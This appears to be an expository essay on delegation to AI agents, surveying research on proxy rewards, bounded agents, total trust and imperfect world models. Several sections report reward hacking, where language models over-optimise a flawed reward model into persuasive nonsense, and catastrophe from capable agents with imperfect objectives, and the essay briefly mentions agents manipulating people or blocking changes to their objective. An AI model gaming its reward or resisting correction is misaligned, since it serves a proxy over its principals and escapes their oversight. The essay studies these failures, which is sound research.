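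Carlsmith tests the argument by applying it to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, these friends would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standards if they had the power to optimise it. Most people might ruin it by each other's standards, and reading the wrong book could change someone's values enough that she would ruin it by her own earlier ones. Few of us believe this about the people we know, and Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better with such power than an agent that only wanted paperclips. That could be because human differences are small in the ways that matter, or because the argument from extreme optimisation is too strong. He also notes that we have little experience of extreme optimisation,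 since nobody has ever had the power to rearrange the universe to suit a single utility function. Someone whose wants are easy to satisfy might leave plenty of room for other people's, and an AI system could perhaps have limited wants too.

### Proxy rewards in language models

Developers of language models already control how hard they optimise a proxy. They commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then tune the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the exact solution to this problem. The tuned model gives an answer with a probability proportional to

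(original probability) × exp(reward/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by an amount N, the error multiplies the answer's weight by exp(N/λ).

Suppose one answer in a thousand from the original model is persuasive nonsense with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 3. All the other answers have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Lowering λ strengthens the optimisation without changing the reward model. Nonsense makes up 0.7 per cent of the tuned model's answers with λ = 1, 5 per cent with λ = 0.5, and 75 per cent with λ = 0.25.

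Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the loss in true reward grows exponentially as the error gets larger and as λ gets smaller. In this example the loss grows very quickly and then levels off, because an answer can't be worse than nonsense. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, as the formula v = au + b would suggest, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. With this kind of penalty, two equivalent reward functions can therefore produce different behaviour unless the developers adjust the penalty too.

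A common remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n models shrinks the loss from independent errors in proportion to 1/√n. Errors that all the models share remain however many models developers add, and such errors are likely when the models all come from the same base model. These results are mathematical; the paper's experiments, on summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers, don't measure the losses from a bad proxy.

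Earlier experiments suggest that such losses are common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some cases, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed.

### Does the definition ask too much?

If an agent can choose any policy, its principal can be guaranteed that it will never prefer the worse of two policies only if its reward function is equivalent to hers or makes it indifferent among all policies. The definition is exactly as strict as this guarantee requires. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is hackable when considered as a proxy for everything the principal values.

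But they admit that their standard is arguably too strict. It counts the dishwashing robot as disagreeing with its principal if the robot would rather wash one more plate than solve climate change. This disagreement is harmless, because the robot is very unlikely to come across a way of solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. The disagreements that matter are the ones that the agent can find and act on, and that would seriously harm the principal.

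Most delegation gives the agent few chances to exploit a mismatch in objectives. An estate agent whose commission makes him slightly too keen on a quick sale has a hackable objective. But he can only bring offers and give advice, and the owner knows roughly what her house is worth and can dismiss him. She would gain very little if his utility function matched hers exactly. The same is true of a machine with a short list of well-understood actions, or one whose designers keep it close to behaviour they have already checked. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward function to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before relying on it.

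The case for an exact match is much stronger when an agent searches widely, acts faster than people can respond and can prevent them from changing its objective. Even then, slightly misjudging how much each thing matters may do little harm if the agent values everything the principal does and its errors stay small in unfamiliar situations. But the principal would need to know that both conditions hold before handing over control, and she can test the agent beforehand only in situations she can create.

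## Why can a limited agent with exactly the right objective still do badly?

Suppose an agent with exactly its principal's utility function has to choose between two options. Option A always yields 10. Option B yields 12 if the agent carries it out correctly, but one time in ten the agent makes a mistake and the result is −100. The agent plans as though it never made mistakes, so it compares 12 with 10 and chooses B. On average, B yields 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8, which is 9.2 less than A.

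This agent may be right about everything except how often it makes mistakes. An engineer could build its error rate into its planning, so that it values B at 0.8 and chooses A. Or he could leave its planning unchanged and lower its utility for a successful B from 12 to 9. It would then also choose A, but it would no longer have the principal's utility function. The principal would still be better off with this agent than with one that shares her utility function but ignores its own mistakes.

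### The designer's reward and the agent's

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer, who is the principal here. They distinguish an objective reward, which measures how well the agent serves the designer, from an internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Designers usually use the same function for both. Sorg, Singh and Lewis suggest that designers instead adjust the internal reward, as they would the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and choose whichever one earns the most objective reward.

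This gives six types of agent. In their names, θ stands for all the agent's settings except its reward, and F stands for the total reward it tries to maximise.

| Internal reward | The designer's usual settings | Best affordable settings | Best settings of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the objective reward | Conventional agent | θ-optimal agent | θ-unbounded agent |
| Whichever serves the designer best | F-optimal agent | Boundedly optimal agent | Unbounded agent |

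Moving right or down in the table never lowers the objective reward, as long as the designer's own reward is among the candidates. Sorg (2011) adds in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that the two agents in the last column do equally well. An agent with the designer's reward and no limits on its design already behaves as well as possible, so a different reward can help only a limited agent. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that it often does.

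### A bird looking for worms

They tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. It learned a model of the world from experience and could use it to plan any number of steps ahead. But the model represented the world only by what the bird could see at that moment, so the bird had no memory of where it had just looked.

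| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bird with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Bird that moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bird with a tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with exactly the right objective did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck exploring the same location. Suppose it has just eaten a worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm can't appear there, but the spot still looks promising because the bird's model records that food was once there. Nothing the bird sees shows that it has already checked. Its model also treats untried actions as having no effect, so it has little reason to explore the other corridors, which the random bird eventually wanders into.

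The tuned reward gives the bird 0.147 for a worm, plus a bonus for taking an action it has not taken recently in its present situation. The bonus is 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.89, about six times the reward for a worm. The bird therefore keeps moving between corridors and finds worms on the way. The bonus partly substitutes for memory, and the bird earns 65 per cent of what the unbounded agent earns by keeping track of where it has looked.

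In another experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching and eating a worm can take up to eight steps. A bird that plans three steps ahead and is six steps away finds no reward on any path, so every action looks equally good and it chooses at random. Here too, a bonus for variety made the search more systematic, and in some cases it helped as much as two extra steps of planning. The bonus didn't help a bird that didn't plan at all, because it moved randomly whatever its reward, or one that planned eight or more steps ahead, because it already did as well as possible with the designer's reward.

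The right bonus depends on the limitation. In a third experiment, the bird could not tell two squares inside a dark room apart. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. A tuned reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions often failed. With that reward, it took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

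Sorg and colleagues designed these tiny worlds to expose each limitation, so the size of the gains may not carry over to other tasks. They also tried a standard benchmark in which a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. Adding a reward for the tip's height helped in every version except the one where the agent represented the arm's position most coarsely.

### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

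The bird's tuned reward still favours eating worms, but Sorg describes a case where the best reward for the agent ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the designer's. An agent on a larger grid can eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish, and the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it and then eat at the right spot. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps.

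An agent with between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total can learn to fish but won't have time to benefit from it. The best reward for this agent strongly favors eating worms and heavily penalizes eating fish. With 26,000 steps or more, the best reward does the opposite, and the penalty for eating worms keeps them from distracting the agent while it learns to fish.

For comparison, Sorg gave the agent the designer's own reward plus a constant and looked for the best constant. The formula v = au + b allows any constant, but the choice affects a learner that starts by valuing every action at 0. If eating worms earns 0.04, it soon looks better than anything the agent hasn't tried. If every reward is lowered by 0.05, eating worms earns −0.01, and untried actions look better. The best constant gave worms a slightly positive reward for agents with fewer than about 40,000 steps and a slightly negative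 one for those with more. Even the best constant did worse than the best reward overall, which made fishing worthwhile from 26,000 steps.

### Equivalent rewards for a short-sighted planner

Potential-based shaping also leaves the policy ordering unchanged but can change a limited agent's behaviour. In the earlier chain of states, a planner that looks only one step ahead stops under the original rewards, because stopping scores 5 and going scores 0. After shaping with potentials of 2, 8 and 0, stopping scores 3 and going scores 5.2, so the planner goes. Going eventually returns 9, compared with 5 for stopping, so the principal gets 4 less when the planner uses the original rewards.

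Sorg proved a general result that explains the difference. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, shaping adds γᴴΦ(s) to the value of each plan, where s is the plan's final state, and subtracts the same constant from every plan. In the chain, the short-sighted planner in effect compares 5 for stopping with 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for going. The potential of 8 acts as an estimate of the value beyond the planner's horizon. Chess programs do the same when they stop searching after a few moves and score the position they have reached.

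A bad estimate can lead the short-sighted planner to a worse choice. Suppose stopping earned 9.5 instead of 5. Stopping would then be the better choice, and the planner would stop under the original rewards. Shaping with a potential of 20 for the next state would make the planner go instead, because 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than 9.5, even though the shaped rewards would still be equivalent to the principal's.

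Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank whole policies the same way, so equivalence guarantees the same behaviour only from an agent that can find the best policy. A limited agent might, for example, add up the next three rewards or update an estimate after each step, and its result can depend on differences that equivalence ignores. The best reward for such an agent may not be equivalent to the principal's. Some planners estimate the value of an action by sampling a few possible futures, which introduces errors throughout the plan, not only at its end. Sorg found that other rewards could correct these errors better than potential-based ones, both in a marble maze and in some versions of Othello.

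### The right reward can be a slow teacher

An agent can also be limited by the time and money available to train it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. Training makes an answer more likely when its reward is higher than that of the language model's other answers. If the language model's usual answers all get nearly the same reward, each training step changes it very little.

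Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time and almost never a terrible one. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and −1 rank these answers correctly, as do rewards of 1, 0 and −1. But the variance of the reward over the model's usual answers is 10,000 times smaller with the first set. Razin and colleagues derive a minimum training time proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so the minimum is about 21 times longer with the first set.

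Those two sets of rewards share only a ranking. The experiments compared proxies with the true reward itself, using an existing reward model to stand in for human preferences. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on this true reward and on several proxies, all put on the same scale. One proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly but barely separated their rewards, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. The five proxies trained on preference data ranked at most 66 per cent of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. Even so, for the first couple of passes through the training data, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking, so the true reward was the better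 training objective only when training ran long enough.

They also found that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another. Presumably, the best reward for a single learner can also change as it improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops a method in which an expert adjusts the rewards to suit the learner's current policy. One aim is to speed up learning without changing which policies are best, which keeps the tuned reward closer to the designer's than a reward that penalizes fish would be.

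### Alignment and capability in delegation games

The fumbling agent has a problem with capability rather than alignment, and Sourbut and colleagues measure the two separately. Their measure of capability depends only on the agent's own utility function. With everyone else's choices held fixed, it is the utility the agent gains over its worst option, divided by the difference between its best and worst options. If the only options are A, worth 10, and B, worth 0.8, the fumbling agent chooses B, so its capability is 0 although its alignment is 1.

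The measures of alignment and capability are provably independent, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other. A highly capable agent whose preferences are the opposite of its principal's is dangerous because it is good at achieving outcomes its principal doesn't want. When several principals each delegate to their own agent, the result can be terrible even if every agent scores extremely well on both measures.

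Small mistakes matter more in these games than they do for a single agent. Suppose two self-driving cars share a road, and each has its own passenger's utility function. Signalling properly is worth 1 to a car's own passenger, signalling a little carelessly is worth 0.95, and not signalling is worth 0. Each passenger also gains 1,000 if the other car signals properly. If both cars are perfectly capable, they signal properly and each passenger gets 1,001. If both have a capability of 95 per cent, they may both signal a little carelessly, and each passenger then gets 0.95. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however small the mistakes are, there is some game in which they do almost as much harm as possible.

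Agents that make no individual mistakes can still fail together. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a robot with exactly its owner's utility function, and each robot can share its tools or keep them. Each owner gets 100 if both robots share and 1 if both keep their tools. If only one shares, its owner gets 0 and the other owner gets 101. Whatever the other robot does, a robot gets its owner 1 more by keeping its tools, so both keep them and each owner gets 99 less than if both had shared. The robots lack the ability to make and keep an agreement, which Sourbut and colleagues count as a collective capability.

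Even when agents cooperate perfectly, a problem remains because multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. When Ana and Ben shared a robot, multiplying her utilities by 10 moved their holiday from the lake to the mountains. The same thing happens if they have separate robots that maximise the sum of the robots' utilities and Ana's robot uses the larger numbers, even though it is still perfectly aligned with her. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents always reach an outcome where no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. To guarantee the highest total utility for the principals, the agents must also scale their utilities in the same proportions as the principals do.

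They tested their measures on small random games, with about ten outcomes each, by varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, and they attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. They also found alignment easier to estimate from limited data. An observer can compare the principal's and agent's payoffs in any outcome that occurs, but judging capability requires knowing what the agent could have achieved instead.

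### Is a tuned reward a tool or a goal?

Defenders of utility equivalence can reply that a tuned reward is a tool for steering an agent, not the agent's goal. The bird's designer wants worms all along and adds the bonus for variety to get them. An extreme example from Sorg supports this reply. A reward of 0 for each action the designer prescribes and −1 for any other will make a planner follow instructions in any environment. It would be odd to say this agent wants to avoid penalties, since the numbers are just a way to write down commands.

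The reply is strongest for systems that use a reward only during training. A trained language model can answer questions without using its reward model, so the objective it now pursues can differ from the reward it was trained on. A designer can use a proxy to speed up early training and still hope that the final system has the right objective.

It is less convincing for an agent that uses its reward to plan at every step. If we gave the bird a perfect memory and left its tuned reward alone, it would look for routes that avoided repetition, since variety earns far more reward than food, and eat when that fitted in. For such an agent, the reward is a goal in the sense that matters to the principal, because it determines what the agent does with any extra ability.

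The fumbling agent has a mild version of this problem. Suppose an engineer improves its hands so that it fumbles only one time in a hundred, but its utility for a successful B is still 9. Option B is now worth 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88 to the principal, but the agent still chooses A. She loses 0.88 each time until somebody changes that utility back. An agent with her exact utility function would have chosen B without any adjustment.

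The loss could be much larger for an agent that becomes very capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents with a fixed, imperfect objective that scores only outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In one of its examples, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid would probably cause a few hiccups at most if it acted at random, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A reward tuned to an agent's limits is an imperfect objective by design, so it may no longer be safe if those limits are removed.

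Tuning also takes computing power, which Sorg acknowledges leaving out of the comparison. To find the bird's reward, the researchers had to run many candidate birds in the same environment, and they might have used some of that computing power for a better bird. Improving an agent can take too much computation to be practical, though. Keeping track of everything the bird has seen is easy on nine squares, but in a larger world there are soon too many possibilities for exact planning.

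*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends basing each part of a reward on an objective that people have stated, rather than on intermediate behaviour that seems helpful, to reduce reward hacking. A designer who followed this advice strictly would not reward the bird for variety, since nobody wants variety for its own sake. The bird would then keep checking the same corridor until somebody improved its memory.

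## When should a principal trust an agent that shares her utility function but not her beliefs?

The bird kept returning to an empty corridor partly because its model of the world was wrong. Even an agent with perfect memory and unlimited planning can let its principal down if their beliefs differ. Suppose the owner and the estate agent in the house sale both value no sale at 0, the modest offer at 0.75 and the full price at 1. The owner thinks a full-price buyer is 60 per cent likely, so refusing the offer is worth 0.6 to her and she wants to accept. The estate agent thinks one is 90 per cent likely, so refusing is worth 0.9 to him and he wants to refuse.

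The principal and her agent disagree only about the market, which he may well know better than she does. If she could hear his estimate first, she could take it into account and decide herself. Delegation is harder to judge because she has to hand over the decision before she knows what he believes.

### Total trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a practical test for relying on someone else's beliefs. You defer to an expert if you would let the expert make any decision for you, provided that the expert used your utilities. Whatever the options are, letting the expert choose must have at least as high an expected utility, by your current beliefs, as any option you could pick yourself.

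They then ask what this requires of the principal's beliefs, and their answer is a condition called total trust. Let X be any quantity that depends on how the world is, and let t be any number. If the principal learns only that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must then expect X to be at least t too. In symbols, with E_π for her expectation and E for the agent's:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

For example, if the owner learns only that the estate agent expects the house to fetch at least £300,000, she must expect at least that much herself. She doesn't have to adopt his exact figure.

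Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal is willing to delegate every decision to an agent that shares her utilities if and only if she totally trusts it. The proof that total trust is sufficient is short when there are only two options, A and B. Ties aside, the agent picks A when it expects the difference A − B to be above 0. Under total trust, learning this would lead the principal to expect A to be at least as good as B. The same reasoning applies when the agent picks B, so she expects the agent's pick to be at least as good as either option chosen in advance. The proof is longer when there are more than two options.

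For the other half, suppose total trust fails. For example, if the principal learned that the agent expected X to be at least 10, she would expect it to be only 7. Now suppose the choice is between X and a guaranteed amount just below 10. Whenever the agent expects X to be at least 10, it takes X, which she thinks is worth 7 on average in those cases. She would expect to do better by taking the guaranteed amount herself.

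### An agent worth trusting and one to avoid

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a world that is in one of two states, a or b. The principal thinks they are equally likely. The agent's beliefs depend on which state is true, and it has to bet on a or b. The right bet wins 1 and the wrong bet loses 1.

| | If a is true | If b is true |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's probability for a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
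| Its expected payoff from betting on a | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Its expected payoff from betting on b | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Its choice | Bets on a | Bets on b |
| Principal's payoff | 1 | 1 |

The principal expects 0 from either bet if she chooses for herself, but she is sure of winning 1 if she delegates. She totally trusts this agent, because its probabilities are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

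The agent is still too cautious for some bets. Suppose it can accept or refuse a bet that wins 1 in state a and loses 5 in state b. Even when a is true, the agent gives it probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and refuses a bet that would have won. But the principal, who considers the two states equally likely, would have refused it too, so she loses nothing by delegating.

Dorst and colleagues also describe an expert that always gives the true state a probability of only 20 per cent. An agent with these beliefs and exactly the principal's utilities makes the wrong bet every time and loses her 1. She could profit by asking it which bet it prefers and making the other, but she should never let it choose.

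### Why one measure of accuracy is not enough

Dorst and colleagues also proved that a principal totally trusts an agent if and only if she expects its estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as her own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if nobody expects to score better by reporting an estimate other than their own. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a simpler proof that uses a single measure to score all of an agent's opinions together instead of one at a time.

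The word "every" is important, as an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues shows. A buyer thinks a house has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, a 10 per cent chance of damp and a 10 per cent chance of subsidence. Her surveyor always recognises a fault when there is one, but he gives even a sound house a 40 per cent chance of having one. By squared error, a common measure of accuracy, she expects him to be more accurate than she is about whether the house has a fault, with an average error of 0.128 compared with her 0.16.

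Now suppose she can buy insurance that costs 1 and pays 3 if the house has a fault. Whatever the surveyor finds, he thinks a fault is at least 40 per cent likely, so he values the insurance at 1.2 or more and will buy it. She thinks a fault is 20 per cent likely, so she values the insurance at 0.6 and expects to lose 0.4 by letting him decide. An agent with a lower average error than its principal may therefore still be the wrong one to make a particular decision.

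Trusting an agent's probabilities is also too weak a condition. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states in which the principal trusts the agent about how likely any statement is, even supposing that another statement is true. A bet wins 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. Whichever of its possible beliefs the agent has, it expects to gain at least 0.3, so it will accept the bet. The principal gives the three states probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, so she expects to lose 0.26. Total trust therefore has to cover every quantity, including the payoff of every possible bet.

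### When the utilities may differ too

Herrmann and colleagues extend the theorem to a principal who is unsure of the agent's utilities as well as its beliefs. They prove that she is willing to delegate every decision if and only if, whenever learning the agent's beliefs and utilities would lead her to prefer one act to another, an agent with those beliefs and utilities has the same preference. It follows that if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, the principal must think it at least as likely once she learns the agent's beliefs and utilities.

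To see why, suppose the principal would prefer act A if she learned the agent's beliefs and utilities, but the agent prefers B. Now consider a choice between A and B that affects the outcome only if the agent has those beliefs and utilities. The agent picks B whenever the choice matters, so the principal would do better to pick A herself. The proof therefore assumes that the decisions she might delegate include conditional ones like this. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that it might choose either option when indifferent.

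The two-state agent lies outside this theorem because it isn't certain of its own beliefs. When a is true, it assigns probability 0.2 to b, where its beliefs would be different. The principal can therefore trust it completely and still disagree with it after learning its beliefs. If she learned that it assigned probability 0.8 to a, she would be sure of a and would want the bet that risks 5 to win 1.

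For an agent that does know its own mind, the condition is extremely strict. Suppose the estate agent shares all the owner's beliefs but values the modest offer at 0.76 instead of her 0.75. If the chance of a full-price buyer is 75.5 per cent, she wants to hold out and he wants to accept. Letting him decide lowers her expected utility by only 0.005, but he still fails the condition. A saboteur would fail it too, so the theorem is a poor guide to how worried she should be.

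### Delegating one kind of decision

Most people hand over only some of their decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a principal who will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her probability for rain is 0.5. The agent's is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she believes the agent is badly underconfident. She is sure that it will rain if the agent's probability is 0.6, and that it won't if the agent's probability is 0.4.

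| Price of the ticket | What the agent does | Her expected gain if she delegates | Her expected gain if she decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Always buys | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | Buys only if it will rain | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | Buys only if it will rain | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Never buys | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse for the principal at any price, and it is better at prices between 0.40 and 0.60. Yet she and the agent would often disagree if she knew its forecast. At a price of 0.90, for example, she would want the ticket if she learned that the agent's forecast was 0.6, but the agent would refuse it.

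Adding one kind of decision undoes this. Suppose the ticket costs 0.90, but the seller cancels the sale unless the agent's probability is 0.6. The principal expects to gain 0.1 half the time, for an average gain of 0.05, but the agent turns the ticket down. She should therefore make this decision herself. Although it is still a bet on rain, its result also depends on what the agent believes.

Dorst and colleagues think most real deference is limited in this way. We defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They conjecture that a principal is willing to delegate every decision that depends on a given question exactly when she totally trusts the agent about that question. They could prove only that willingness to delegate implies such trust, and left the converse open.

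### What a more capable agent runs into

So far the principal and the agent have faced the same decisions. Herrmann and colleagues call the acts available to an agent its "reach", and point out that an agent with greater reach will face different decisions. An AI system might be able to manipulate people in ways its principal can't, or end up in high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have entered.

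To illustrate this, they suppose that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and utilities, and that each opens a box if its average payoff is at least 0. Alice will come across one of three boxes, with equal probability. Bob will come across one of five.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Decision | Who may find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
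| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Alice gets an average of (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, if she acts for herself, and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 if Bob acts for her. She would therefore still be better off with Bob if he charged her a fee of 1, even though their interests conflict over the fee. A perfectly aligned agent that could find only the first three boxes would be worth less to her than Bob is.

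By the same reasoning, even much worse misalignment can be tolerable. If the best Alice can get for herself is 2, and Bob can only choose between giving her 3 and giving her 5, she should hire him even if he wants to hurt her.

Reach can also make a perfectly aligned agent worse for the principal. Suppose Bob is as likely to end up in a dispute where he must lose either 10 or 12 as he is to find any one of the five boxes. He chooses to lose 10, as Alice would. Her average then drops to (9.5 − 10)/6, or about −0.08, and she does better without him. Deciding whether to trust a more capable agent is hard in practice because Alice has to know in advance what problems it will meet, including some she has never faced.

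### Errors in a model of the world

An agent that acts in steps needs beliefs about what its actions lead to. In a Markov decision process, these are its estimates of the transition probabilities, often called its world model. Suppose the delivery robot now has its principal's utilities, which are 10 for the front door, 0 for the back door and 4 for the slow road. The shortcut actually leads to the front door 30 per cent of the time, so it is worth 3. In the robot's world model the chance is 50 per cent, so it values the shortcut at 5 and takes it instead of the slow road.

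*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this kind of failure in general. With the reward function held fixed, a world model is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under the model but lower under the true transition probabilities. This can happen without ill will, because training favours whatever scores well in the model, including behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong.

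The definition is modeled on the one for reward hacking, and the main result is similar. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all equally good. This remains true if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

A wrong model and a wrong reward function can also produce the same behavior. The paper proves that whenever a model error reverses the ranking of two policies, some error in the reward function would have reversed it too. Somebody who watches the robot take the shortcut can't tell whether it misjudges the odds or cares less than its principal about the front door. The converse doesn't hold, because if the rewards depend only on the action taken, and each policy under consideration chooses its actions the same way in every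 state, then a mistake about the rewards can change the ranking of those policies but a mistake about where actions lead can't.

#### Why a short list of policies is less reassuring here

When the error is in the reward function, for almost any finite list of policies there is a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward but never reverses a preference. The proof relies on gradually turning the reward function into its opposite. Transition probabilities have no such opposite, because each must lie between 0 and 1 and those for any action must add up to 1.

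The paper gives three policies for which no such world model exists. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a right action, which earns 1, and a wrong action, which earns 0. One policy always takes the right action, another always takes the wrong one, and the third takes the right action only in the first state. The first policy earns the most, the second earns nothing, and the third earns something in between, wherever the actions lead. Every world model therefore gives the same ranking, so none can differ from the truth in the harmless way that the reward theorem guarantees.

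The missing guarantee is harmless in this example because no error in the model can mislead the agent. But it rules out a general theorem like the one for rewards, and the paper leaves open which finite lists would allow one. A designer can't assume that some errors will be harmless just because her list is short, so she has to check that the model ranks the policies on it correctly.

#### How far ahead a flawed model can safely look

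Ignoring small reversals gives a more useful guarantee. The paper limits how large a reversal can be, given the model's largest error about any action and how far ahead the agent looks. In its worst case, a machine earns 1 per step for as long as it runs, and either of two buttons keeps it running. One button has a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking the machine for good, and the agent is wrong about which.

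With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing the safe button returns 10 and always pressing the risky one returns about 9.17, so the error lowers the return by about 0.83. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 50.3, so the same small error loses about half of the possible return. An agent with a flawed model may do better by looking less far ahead, unlike the short-sighted planners in the earlier examples, which would have done better by looking further.

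### What the theorems assume

The theorems on delegation treat the principal and the agent as ideal reasoners who have a probability for everything relevant and maximise expected utility. The principal must also have probabilities for what the agent might believe and want. The proofs cover only finitely many possible states of the world. Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems rarely fit this description, but argue that opaque reasoning can only make delegation harder. That is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it. The results on world models likewise assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can always see which state it is in.

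Researchers have begun to test whether language models act as if they had beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probability was already known, although they added little for the strongest models. A principal who asked for the probabilities and decided for herself would therefore lose a little of the information available to the model.

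Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded questions to each model about each of 500 cases. They did this for kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were less predictable and more easily swayed by how a question framed the decision.

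This is good evidence that the strongest models are consistent enough that talking about their beliefs is useful, at least on questions with two possible answers. Testing for consistency doesn't test for total trust, because a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong, like the expert that always favours the false state. Neither study tested whether a model shares anyone's utilities.

A principal might instead find out by trial and error whether she does better by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues ran simple simulations in which a principal repeatedly chose between acting herself and delegating, and she tended to settle on the better choice. They recommend trial and error only where the stakes are low or the situation will recur, because a principal can't apply what she learns from a mistake if she never faces the choice again.

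## What problems remain when principal and agent receive the same payoff?

Suppose Ana's robot has exactly her utility function and started out with the same beliefs. The two still make separate choices, and each may know things the other doesn't. Economists call a group of decision-makers in this position a team (Radner, 2018, in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*). Jacob Marschak introduced the idea in 1955, and he and Radner developed it in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, points out that the common beliefs are crucial, so the theory doesn't cover the owner and the estate agent who disagreed about the market.

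Members of a team play a common-payoff game, in which every outcome gives all the players the same payoff. They have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat each other, but they can still do badly.

### A plan that nobody can improve alone

Ana and the robot must each choose A or B without knowing the other's choice. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise.

The best joint plan is for both to choose A. But if each expects the other to choose B, both will choose B, because switching to A alone would give both of them 0 instead of 5. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) calls a plan person-by-person optimal when no member can improve it by changing only their own part. The best joint plan is always person-by-person optimal, because anything that helps one member helps the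 team. In this game, the plan for both to choose B is also person-by-person optimal, even though it earns half as much.

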